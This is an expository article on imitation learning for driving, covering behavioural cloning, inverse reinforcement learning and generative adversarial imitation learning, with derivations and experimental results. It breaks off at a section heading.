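# Generative adversarial imitation learning, hierarchical policies and the recovery of a driver's implicit objective

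## Learning to drive from demonstrations: the basic ideas

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to perform a task from recordings of a person or another system performing it. Driving was one of its first uses. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts the ALVINN project at Carnegie Mellon University among the field's earliest successes. Its neural network, which had a single hidden layer of five units, learned to turn images into driving commands, and the system later drove across North America. Imitation learning is appealing because a competent driver can show how to merge onto a motorway far more easily than write down what makes a merge good.

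Osa and colleagues divide the field into methods that copy the behaviour of the demonstrator (called the "expert" in many papers) directly and methods that try to learn the hidden objective behind it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed a method that draws on both approaches. It trains a system until a classifier cannot tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. Later researchers added a hierarchy, in which one part of the system chooses a manoeuvre or a route and another carries it out. It remains an open question how far any of these methods recovers what a driver cares about, above all safety, rather than only the statistics of how the driver drove.

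### A car in traffic as a decision problem

When a car follows a van down a city street towards a pedestrian crossing, the *state* describes the situation at one moment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines it as the smallest set of variables that, together with future control inputs, determines how the system will evolve, regardless of its history. The choice of variables depends on the task. Position, heading and speed may be enough for a car finding its way through a city, while a racing car's state must also include its tyres and suspension. In traffic, the state must also cover the van, the crossing and anyone about to step off the kerb.

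An *action* is what the driver does next, such as a steering angle and a pressure on a pedal. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state for a given state and action; they are probabilities because the van may or may not brake. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A *reward* r(s, a) puts a number on each state and action, perhaps a little for progress and a large negative amount for a collision. (A cost is a reward with its sign flipped.) The agent tries to make the expected discounted sum of rewards large:

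E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, reduces the weight of later steps. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a collision ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a collision a minute away about 0.25% as much. Choosing γ therefore means assuming how far ahead the driver cares.

These pieces, with a distribution over starting states, make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so whoever designs the state for a real road must include anything from the past that still matters. If a cyclist has just disappeared behind the van and the state leaves the cyclist out, a driver who hangs back will seem, in the data, to be slow for no reason.

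In imitation learning the recordings hold states and actions. The reward column is missing.

### Copying actions, and how small errors grow

*Behavioural cloning* treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem. It trains the policy to give high probability to the action the demonstrator took in each recorded state, usually by minimising the average of −log π(a | s) over the data. It needs no simulator or reward.

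Its weakness is that errors feed back into later decisions. Suppose the recorded driver never strays more than 20 centimetres from the middle of the lane. If a small steering error puts the copy 50 centimetres out, it has no examples to guide its next action, and a bad action takes it even further from anything in the recordings. This mismatch between training and deployment is called *covariate shift*.

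Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard bound. If the copy errs with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits, and each step costs at most 1, then over T steps its total cost can exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²ε. The copy has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability about ε, and in the worst case every later step also goes wrong. With ε at one in a thousand, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps it allows 1,000 units, equivalent to failing at every step.

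They also tested the effect on a kart in a 3D racing game. A human drove laps of a track that floats in space, where a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. From these laps, a simple linear controller learned to steer five times a second using shrunken images of the game. Adding more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from the controller's mistakes. An algorithm called DAgger fixed this. The learned policy drives, the human gives the correct steering for the states it reached, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to the data. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off.

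Results from one track in a game are weak evidence about real roads, but the mathematics behind the remedy is directly relevant to safety. Ross and colleagues replace T²ε with uTε, where ε now measures errors in the states the learned policy itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. u is small for a kart drifting towards the edge of the track, because the human can steer back, but large for a car that has braked too late at a crossing, because no later skill can undo the error.

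Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic penalty from compounding errors is not inevitable. The penalty grows only linearly with the length of the task if training uses the logarithmic loss above, the demonstrator is deterministic, the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own, and the same policy applies at every step. If the total reward also stays within a fixed range, the penalty does not grow at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learned policies did no worse on longer tasks.

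Steering is continuous, though, so a copy will almost never reproduce the demonstrator's exact angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that the earlier guarantees require a kind of accuracy that is unattainable with continuous actions. They construct systems in which disturbances die away by themselves and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. Even there, any smooth, deterministic copy trained on recordings alone has an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task, relative to its error on the demonstrator's data. The proof uses two possible systems that cannot be distinguished from the recordings, where the correction that stabilises one destabilises the other. Unlike these systems, a car does not recover from every disturbance by itself. If its heading is slightly off and the wheel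 is held still, it drifts steadily out of its lane.

This worst case can be avoided. Simchowitz and colleagues find that compounding stays limited when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out over states. It also eases with more elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time ("action chunking"). *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a general bound, C(H) · ε for a task of H steps, and includes a case where the error grows as 2 to the power H. How far errors compound therefore depends on C(H), the rate at which a particular environment magnifies a mistake. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is running, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy will meet. A thousand more hours of uneventful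 commuting may add very little of that coverage.

### Working back from behaviour to a reward

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximises a given reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists expert drivers in traffic among the typical subjects, along with physicians whose treatment decisions imply some trade-off between risk and benefit.

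Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the hoped-for advantage of inverse reinforcement learning with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Behavioural cloning learns to turn right at a particular junction, but not what to do at junctions the demonstrator never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might instead infer a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to streets that aren't in the demonstrations. A reward may also carry over to a different vehicle, for which the demonstrator's exact actions would be wrong.

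The classical version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ might list speed, gap to the car ahead and distance from the lane centre. Any policy whose expected discounted feature totals equal the demonstrator's then earns the same expected discounted reward, whatever the weights w are. The policy does as well as the driver by the driver's own standard, even though no one has identified that standard. This holds only if φ includes everything the driver cares about, such as how well they can see into a side street.

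Matching features therefore does not settle the weights. Setting them all to zero makes every policy equally good, the demonstrator's included, and many less trivial choices fit too. Researchers need a rule for choosing among the candidates, and the most widely used one is *maximum causal entropy*. Of all the policies that match the demonstrator's feature totals, it selects the one whose actions are most random given the state. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the form this policy must take:

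π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Here b runs over all available actions, and Q(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows, with a bonus for keeping later choices random. In this model, the demonstrator picks better actions more often, but not always. If Q is 2 units higher for braking than for carrying on, the driver brakes 88% of the time, and if it is 5 units higher, 99.3% of the time.

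Allowing for mistakes makes the method usable on people, since one clumsy action in the data no longer rules out every sensible reward. But the method assumes that mistakes become exponentially rarer as the reward they lose increases, which may not hold for a driver glancing at a phone.

The entropy is "causal" because at each step it takes into account only what the driver could have known at that step. Gleave and Toyer warn that an older formula, which scores whole trajectories by their return, produces risk-seeking behaviour when outcomes are partly random. For example, if a driver overtakes on a blind bend and happens to meet nobody, the run scores well, so the formula gives it a high probability, as if the driver could have chosen for the road to be empty.

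Economists derived the same choice rule by assuming that people always take the best action, but that each option's value includes a private "shock" the analyst never sees. Kang proves that, for a suitable distribution of shocks, the two models predict exactly the same data. So if a driver brakes late on one approach in a hundred, we cannot tell from the record whether the driver lapsed or had a good reason that the sensors missed, and the difference matters for judging safety.

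To fit the reward, an algorithm guesses the weights, solves for the policy they imply, compares its feature totals with the demonstrator's, adjusts the weights and repeats. Ho and Ermon point out that every round requires solving an entire reinforcement-learning problem, which their adversarial method avoids. They add that inverse reinforcement learning avoids compounding error because it evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps. But the exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to inverse methods, unless the learner can try out its policy in the environment. Inferring a reward is therefore not enough by itself, and much of the protection comes from practice in the environment or a simulator.

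### Occupancy measures and options

Two further definitions do a good deal of work in adversarial and hierarchical imitation. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The last factor is the probability that the car is in state s at step t when it follows π. The values of ρ add up to 1/(1 − γ), and some writers, including Kang, multiply them by 1 − γ to get a probability distribution. The definition is useful because a policy's expected discounted reward is Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) for any reward function r, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected discounted reward.

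Ho and Ermon also rely on a one-to-one match between policies and occupancy measures. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of action a in that state. For a state that the policy never enters, the division is zero by zero, so the measure doesn't define the right action there. Finite recordings make this gap much larger, because in any sizeable environment most state-action pairs are never recorded. A learner that matched the record exactly would have to avoid all of these pairs merely for lack of data.

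A small difference in occupancy can also be misleading. Suppose collisions make up one ten-millionth of the demonstrator's normalised occupancy and one millionth of the copy's. These shares differ by less than one part in a million, but the copy's is ten times as large.

Drivers plan over periods longer than tenths of a second. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extends actions to include *options*, which are policies that run for a period of time and respond to changes along the way. An option has a set of states in which it may start, a sub-policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a probability of ending at each step. For example, "brake to 5 m/s" may start at any speed above 5 m/s, its sub-policy sets the brake pressure, and it ends with certainty when the car reaches 5 m/s. A *hierarchical policy* has a high level that picks an option, goal or route and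 a low level that produces the steering and pedal movements. A driving log normally contains only the movements, so someone has to specify the options or infer them.

### Behaviour, reward and objective

Imitation might recover any of three things, and a result showing that it recovered one can easily be mistaken for evidence that it recovered another. For example, a driver might slow to 30 km/h outside a school every weekday morning.

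The least ambitious target is the driver's *behaviour in the recorded situations*, so that the copy slows down where the driver did. A more ambitious target is *a reward that reproduces the behaviour*. Many rewards fit the record, including a reward for driving at 30 km/h at those map coordinates, a penalty for speed near children or, if there is a camera on the wall, a penalty for fines. The most ambitious target is the driver's *implicit objective*, meaning what the driver was trying to achieve or avoid. The driver may have slowed down to protect the children, to avoid a fine, or for both reasons.

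All these rewards agree on the recorded mornings, so more recordings of the same mornings will not distinguish them. Gleave and Toyer note that some differences between rewards are harmless because they never change the best policy, while others do change it, though possibly only in states the demonstrator never visited. The usual test of a trained policy, on new recordings from the same street, therefore checks only whether the policy reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour.

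Evidence about the driver's objective has to come from changed conditions. If the camera is removed, or the school moves to another road, the candidate rewards favour different driving. If the policy is transferred to a loaded van with twice the stopping distance, a reward that captured concern for the children should make it brake earlier, whereas copied pedal movements would stop the van too late. Another test is a ball rolling out between parked cars on a street where that has never happened. Correct behaviour under changes of road, vehicle and hazard would support the claim that a method had found what the driver cared about, though each success rules out only the rewards that would have failed that test.

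Driving makes this unusually hard. Safety matters most in the seconds before a crash, and a driver's concern for it would show most clearly then. But careful drivers are seldom in that situation, so the better the demonstrator, the fewer examples of it the data contains.

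## Generative adversarial imitation learning: derivation, algorithm and first tests

Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a cost from the recordings, then runs reinforcement learning on that cost to get a driving policy. Ho and Ermon asked why anyone who only wants the policy should learn a cost first, especially as researchers often judged inverse methods by how well the final policy performed. They worked out which policy the two stages produce, then developed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) to learn that policy directly.

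### Which policy the two stages produce

Ho and Ermon work with costs rather than rewards. Their inverse stage looks for the cost function c that maximises

−ψ(c) + min_π [ −H(π) + E_π[c] ] − E_E[c]

E_π[c] is the expected discounted cost of a policy π, and E_E[c] is the demonstrator's. H(π) is the policy's causal entropy. A good c gives the demonstrator a low expected cost and every other policy, including the best of them, a higher one. The *regulariser* ψ(c) penalises the cost function. Without it, c would fit the quirks of a small data set, because c can be any function, with a separate value for every state and action. The second stage finds the policy that minimises −H(π) + E_π[c], using the c chosen in the first stage.

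Writing expected costs in terms of the occupancy measure ρ lets both stages work on a single function:

L(ρ, c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ (ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) c(s, a)

Here ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. L is convex in ρ and concave in c. The valid occupancy measures form a convex set, defined by the conservation rule that discounted visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Under these conditions, minimising over ρ first or maximising over c first leads to the same saddle point of L, formed by the cost from the first stage and the policy from the second.

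So take c first. For a fixed ρ, the best c achieves the maximum of Σ (ρ − ρ_E) c − ψ(c). Mathematicians call this maximum the *convex conjugate* of ψ and write it ψ*(ρ − ρ_E). What remains is a problem about policies alone, which is Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.1:

policy from the two stages = argmin_π [ −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) ]

The cost function no longer appears in the formula. Inferring a cost and then optimising it amounts to looking for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's, with a preference for random actions. The regulariser ψ defines what "close" means. The driver enters the formula only through ρ_E, which records how often the driver took each action in each state.

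The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions, while most of the experiments use continuous ones. A conference reviewer of Ho and Ermon's paper pointed out that it was unclear whether the theory carries over entirely to the continuous case, and the published version keeps the restriction.

### Exact matching, and what the cost then means

Suppose ψ is constant, so that it penalises all cost functions equally. If the learner visits some state-action pair even slightly more often than the demonstrator, c can be made arbitrarily large on that pair, and the maximum over c is infinite. The maximum is finite only if the two visit every pair equally often. Proposition 3.2 proves formally that, without regularisation, the final policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure.

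The published proposition assumes that ρ_E is positive everywhere. For a driver, this would mean at least occasionally taking every possible action in every possible state, including accelerating towards someone on a crossing. Real drivers don't do this. Elsewhere, Ho and Ermon assume that the inverse problem has a solution.

The proof also shows that the learned costs c(s, a) are *dual variables* (Lagrange multipliers), which economists call shadow prices. Exact matching minimises −H(ρ) subject to one constraint per state-action pair, ρ(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a), and each cost enforces one of these constraints. The cost measures how much the minimum of −H(ρ) would change if the demonstrator's frequency for that pair shifted slightly.

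One valid set of these prices needs no optimisation to find:

c(s, a) = −log π_E(a | s)

With this cost, the learner's objective −H(π) + E_π[c] becomes the expected discounted sum of log π(a | s) − log π_E(a | s). That sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is never negative and is zero when the learner copies the demonstrator. So a cost that amounts to "do whatever the demonstrator tends to do" is a valid solution to the inverse problem. For the driver who slows to 30 km/h outside the school, this cost is low at 30 km/h because the driver drove at that speed, and it contains nothing about children or cameras. Many other costs solve the problem equally well, and some may be about children, but unregularised matching gives no reason to prefer those.

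### From a penalty on costs to a classifier

Exact matching is also impractical because it needs one constraint for every pair of state and action. Older *apprenticeship learning* methods avoid this by allowing only costs built from a short list of features. In Ho and Ermon's framework, they correspond to a ψ that is zero for permitted costs and infinite for others. If the permitted costs are weighted sums of features, with a limit on the size of the weights, the method is *feature expectation matching*, which minimises the distance between the two policies' feature totals. If the weights must instead be non-negative and add up to one, the learner minimises its worst excess cost on any single feature. Both methods scale to large problems, but they imitate well only if the features capture what explains the demonstrator's behaviour.

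Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that permits rich cost functions and stays tractable. They chose

ψ_GA(c) = E_E[ g(c(s, a)) ], with g(x) = −x − log(1 − eˣ) for x < 0

and an infinite penalty if any cost is zero or above. The average runs over the demonstrator's data, so the penalty adapts to each data set. It is steep for costs near zero: g is 2.45 at −0.1, falls to its minimum of 1.39 at −0.69, and is back up to 3.05 at −3. The cost function with the smallest penalty is therefore perfectly flat on the demonstrator's data, at −log 2. That number will come up again.

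The formula looks arbitrary until one works out its conjugate. The contribution of a single pair is

(ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ρ_E g(c) = ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − eᶜ)

because the −x inside g cancels the −ρ_E c. Since c is negative, eᶜ lies between 0 and 1, so it can stand for a probability. Writing it as 1 − D gives

ψ*_GA(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max_D Σ [ ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) ]

This is the score of a classifier, the *discriminator*, which takes a state-action pair and outputs D(s, a), the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon use D for the opposite probability, so D and 1 − D are swapped in their formulas.) The search for the worst-case cost function is now an ordinary classification problem, which neural networks handle well.

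Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced the same contest two years earlier in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), where a generator produces data, typically images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Their analysis carries over directly. Let p be the demonstrator's share of visits to a pair and q the learner's. The score p log D + q log(1 − D) is highest where p/D = q/(1 − D), that is, at

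D = p / (p + q)

Putting this back in gives −log 4 + 2·JS(p, q). JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to the midpoint between them. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Up to constants, GAIL therefore minimises

JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π)

where λ sets the strength of the preference for random actions.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) note in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that this divergence is symmetric, so it penalizes a learner as much for doing things the demonstrator never does as for leaving out things the demonstrator does. It is also bounded, so no single state can contribute an infinite penalty. They suspect that boundedness helps with human demonstrations, which a learner often cannot match exactly.

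Boundedness also has a drawback for safety, because the divergence can give a small difference in lane use far more weight than a large relative rise in collisions. The tenfold rise in collisions described earlier, from one ten-millionth of normalised occupancy to one millionth, adds only about 0.0000002 to the divergence. If the demonstrator splits its time evenly between two lanes and the learner splits it 51 to 49, that adds about 0.00005, more than 200 times as much.

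### A worked example

ALITTLE example has one state, a van slowing down ahead, and two actions, braking and carrying on. The demonstrator brakes 90% of the time, and the learner currently brakes 60%. The best discriminator gives D = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 for braking and D = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 for carrying on.

The cost was c = log(1 − D), so the reward is −log(1 − D). Braking earns 0.92 and carrying on earns 0.22. A learner that follows this reward will brake more often, as it should. But the reward changes as the learner does:

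| Learner's shares (brake, carry on) | D (brake, carry on) | Reward (brake, carry on) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.92, 0.22 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.49, 0.67 | 0.67, 1.10 |

Once the shares match, D is 0.5 everywhere and both actions earn a reward of log 2, or 0.69. This is the flat cost that the regulariser penalises least. If the learner overshoots and brakes 95% of the time, carrying on earns the higher reward, although the demonstrator does it only one time in ten. The reward changes across the three rows because it tracks the gap between learner and demonstrator, while the demonstrator's preferences stay the same.

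Kang argues more generally that the log-odds of the best discriminator, log D − log(1 − D), equal the log of the ratio of the demonstrator's occupancy to the learner's, and that no reward can be extracted from this ratio without further assumptions. Fitting a value function Q separately and subtracting the discounted value of the next state, which would normally leave the reward, doesn't help either. Matching occupancy constrains only an average of the errors in that calculation, so errors in opposite directions can cancel across different parts of the road.

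A discriminator kept from a perfect run and used to train a new driver from scratch would therefore reward every way of driving equally, at least in the states the demonstrator visited. An entropy bonus would keep the learner slightly more random than the demonstrator, so D would not become completely uniform, but Ho and Ermon set its weight λ to zero on all their tasks except one. A later variant, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, changes the form of the discriminator specifically to avoid this uniform reward.

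Even before the learner matches the demonstrator, the reward measures how unusual a state-action pair is rather than how harmful. Suppose the demonstrator never hit a pedestrian and never ran the wipers in dry weather. If the learner does both, a perfect discriminator gives D = 0 in each case, so both actions receive the same reward of 0 in that step. A collision also changes what happens next, and the simulator may end the run there, which introduces other biases.

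### The algorithm

In practice both the policy and the discriminator are neural networks, and neither ever gets to its optimum before the other moves. The algorithm starts with random weights and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights by one gradient step, so that D rises on the demonstrator's pairs and falls on the learner's.
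3. Adjust the policy by one step of reinforcement learning, with −log(1 − D) as the reward.

Generative adversarial imitation learning needs less computation than earlier inverse methods because its third step improves the policy only slightly each time. Ho and Ermon used *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO) for this step, which limits how far the policy's action probabilities may move in one update. The limit matters because a batch of simulated runs gives only a noisy estimate of which changes would improve the policy.

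The update makes an action more likely in proportion to Q(s, a), the discounted sum of rewards from that action onwards. This is how the method deals with compounding errors. When a GAIL learner drifts 50 centimetres from the middle of the lane, D is low because the demonstrator never goes there, and it stays low until the car is back in the middle. Steering back leads to higher rewards later, so the policy learns to do it even though the demonstrations contain no recoveries. It has to discover the correction by trial and error, whereas DAgger gets it from the human.

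### Tests on nine simulated tasks

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine control problems, none of them about driving. Three were classic reinforcement learning tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum and getting an underpowered car up a hill. The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, simulated bodies learn to move forwards. Humanoid was the largest, with 376 numbers describing the state and 17 describing the action.

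Every task had a known cost function. Ho and Ermon trained the demonstrators by running TRPO on those costs, then recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with the two apprenticeship methods, feature expectation matching and the worst-case version (game-theoretic apprenticeship learning). All methods used the same policy architecture, and GAIL and the apprenticeship methods got the same amount of simulator time.

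On the three classic tasks, GAIL did consistently better than cloning, though the apprenticeship methods were often close to the demonstrator too. The six MuJoCo tasks separated the methods more clearly. These are average scores from the tables in Ho and Ermon's preprint, where higher is better and GAIL has no entropy bonus:

| Task (fewest and most trajectories) | Demonstrator | Cloning, fewest | GAIL, fewest | Cloning, most | GAIL, most |
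|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4, 25) | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
| Hopper (4, 25) | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| Walker (4, 25) | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 | 1,599 | 6,832 |
| Ant (4, 25) | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid (80, 240) | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher (4, 18) | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7 on the first five tasks, whatever the amount of data. On Hopper, GAIL matched the demonstrator with only four trajectories of 50 state-action pairs each, while the policy learned by cloning barely moved.

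The results of the two apprenticeship methods show how a restricted set of costs can limit imitation. On Ant, both were consistently worse than choosing actions at random. On Humanoid, feature expectation matching scored about 5,100 with 80 trajectories and 5,200 with 240, roughly half the demonstrator's score, so a lack of data does not explain the gap.

On Reacher, by contrast, cloning did better than GAIL with four trajectories. GAIL's average was worse than the random policy's −43, and a small entropy bonus raised it only to −32. The methods were about level with 11 trajectories, and cloning was ahead again with 18. Ho and Ermon did not explain the result, and a reviewer complained about that. One plausible reason is that Reacher's arm is fixed to a base and can't fall over, so small errors may hardly compound. That would remove cloning's main disadvantage, while GAIL would still have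 the difficulties of adversarial training.

### What the comparison cost, and how it has held up

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a great deal of interaction with the environment. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, training ran for 500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 25 million steps per policy, and Humanoid took three times as many steps. At ten steps a second, 25 million steps would be 29 days of non-stop driving, and the policy would drive badly for much of that time. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that this is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the demonstrators from the true costs. A reviewer thought the paper should have given the limitation more emphasis. Training a driver with GAIL therefore depends on a simulator, and the learned driver can be only as realistic as the simulated traffic it trained in.

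Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning significantly. Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices, found that this usually helps very little. The discriminator starts out random, so updates based on it quickly undo what cloning had achieved. Reusing old experience did help. TRPO learns only from the latest batch of runs, whereas *off-policy* algorithms also learn from earlier ones and need far less simulation.

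Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, raise a different doubt, about the comparison with cloning. Ho and Ermon had kept only some of the steps from each recorded trajectory. In practice, collecting trajectories is the expensive part, so nobody would discard steps, and cloning does better when it gets all of them. Arulkumaran and Lillrank repeated the test with complete trajectories, a public data set, an off-policy version of GAIL with later improvements, and an equal tuning budget for each method.

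With five trajectories, GAIL still scored far higher than cloning, reaching 5,439 on Ant against 588. With 25, cloning reached 85% of GAIL's score on Ant, 94% on Hopper and 98% on Walker, but only 49% on HalfCheetah. GAIL needed a million simulator steps for this, a small fraction of the original number, while cloning needed none. GAIL's advantage with scarce data therefore shrinks as recordings accumulate, and companies that record driving have a lot of them.

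### Scored against a known objective

All of these scores use the cost function on which the demonstrator was trained, or a standard reward for the same task. High scores are good evidence that the learner matched the demonstrator's behaviour, but they do not help identify which objective produced it, because a learner with the demonstrator's occupancy measure will equal the demonstrator's score on any cost function. Ho and Ermon also did not change the body or the surroundings between demonstration and test, which might have distinguished the candidate objectives.

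The task's reward is a less reliable measure of imitation when the demonstrators are human. Orsini and colleagues used recordings of people operating a simulated five-fingered hand to open a door and hammer a nail. The reward for the door task is highest when the door is fully open, but people decided for themselves when they had finished and may have stopped slightly short. They were therefore not pursuing exactly the built-in reward, though Orsini and colleagues still considered it a reasonable measure. People also paused to think, so the recordings contain periods of inactivity that a learner may copy.

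Design choices that worked best on demonstrations from trained agents were often not the best on human demonstrations, and the discriminator overfitted more easily to human idiosyncrasies. Orsini and colleagues had only two tasks with human data and are careful about generalising, but they conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. A recording of a commuter on a motorway also lacks a reward function, whereas a door-opening task has one written by someone who knew the task. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as driving well before scoring anything.

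## How adversarial imitation fails in training

Part of GAIL's success on simulated walking tasks may have had little to do with the demonstrations. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) fixed the discriminator's output at D = 0.5 for every state and action, so that it carried no information, and trained a learner on the usual reward, −log(1 − D). On Hopper, this learner scored around 1,000, about a third of the demonstrator's score and more than cloning achieved with real demonstrations. A Hopper run ends if the robot falls, so even a constant reward of 0.69 per step gives the learner a reason to stay upright. A good score therefore doesn't show that the discriminator learned anything about the demonstrator.

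### Rewards that depend on how long a run lasts

The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, and a learner normally gets nothing more once a run has ended, so it can increase its return by prolonging the run, whatever the demonstrator did. Suppose a learner enters a roundabout where the demonstrator takes the second exit and the run ends there. With γ = 0.99, leaving after ten steps with a reward of 0.9 each gives a discounted return of 0.9 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) / (1 − 0.99), or about 8.6. Circling forever with a reward of only 0.2 a step gives 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20. The learner therefore gets a higher return by circling, even though a reward of 0.2 means that D is 0.18, so the discriminator correctly rates the circling as unlikely to be the demonstrator's.

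Further training should lower D for circling, but leaving is better only when the circling reward drops below 0.086 a step, which requires D to be below about 0.08. The demonstrator also drives part of the way round, which keeps D higher on that stretch.

Kostrikov and colleagues give a smaller example in which a single detour increases the learner's return. The demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner that goes back once from 2 to 1 before finishing collects the reward for the first move twice. With γ = 0.99, the detour gives a higher return than the direct route if the first move's reward is more than about 2% of the final move's. For this learner, an ideal discriminator gives the two moves rewards of 0.69 and 1.10, so the first is 63% of the second.

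Some implementations use log D as the reward, which is never positive, so every extra step lowers the total. That suits the roundabout but not a motorway. On an endless motorway, a learner that matches the demonstrator has D = 0.5 and gets −0.69 a step, or −69 in total. If it swerves into the barrier at once and ends the run, it gets only −6.9, even with D as low as 0.001. A third formula, the log-odds log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign. But early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the demonstrator, so the rewards are mostly negative and learners tend to end their runs early.

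GAIL's derivation avoids this bias by assuming that every policy's occupancy measure has the same total, 1/(1 − γ). Episodes that end early violate this assumption unless the occupancy measure also includes the time after they end.

### A learned reward for the end of a run

Kostrikov and colleagues' correction does count that time. An *absorbing state* is one that the learner enters when a run ends and never leaves. Its reward is usually zero by default, without anyone having chosen that number. Discriminator-Actor-Critic adds the absorbing state to both the demonstrator's and the learner's data, marked by an extra input, and the discriminator determines its reward as for any other state. The return from the last step T becomes

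R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_abs) / (1 − γ)

If the discriminator's output D is 0.5 for the absorbing state, the value of leaving the roundabout rises from 8.6 to about 71, compared with 20 for circling. Calculating the absorbing state's value directly from the formula was much less stable than adding the state to the data and letting the algorithm estimate its value.

The absorbing state's other inputs are all zero, so a crash and an arrival lead to the same state. The correction removes the built-in incentive to prolong or shorten a run, but only the steps before the end can distinguish a crash from an arrival.

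In two tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block up against another. People demonstrated both tasks in virtual reality. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no correction, the learner failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. With the full method, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

Orsini and colleagues found the same bias in a much larger study. On five of their ten tasks, run length varies and longer runs go with better behaviour. Without an absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better on these five tasks than the other formulas, but adding one removed its advantage. They conclude that much of the learning had come from reward bias rather than imitation. Four of the five tasks are Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, where GAIL far outscored cloning in Ho and Ermon's tests. But GAIL also won by a wide margin on HalfCheetah, where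 all runs have the same length, so the bias cannot explain all of its lead.

Discriminator-Actor-Critic is also off-policy. It trains both the policy and the discriminator on samples of the learner's past steps and recalculates the reward for each sample with the latest discriminator. This cut the number of interactions by a factor of about ten on average. Within a million steps, the method outperformed GAIL on every task in the comparison.

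Reusing samples from earlier policies has a theoretical drawback, because the discriminator then compares the demonstrator with a mixture of all the policies the learner has followed since training began. The reward therefore partly reflects mistakes that the learner no longer makes. Reweighting the samples would correct this, but the weights are hard to estimate, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that training worked well without them.

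### Shortcuts that identify the source

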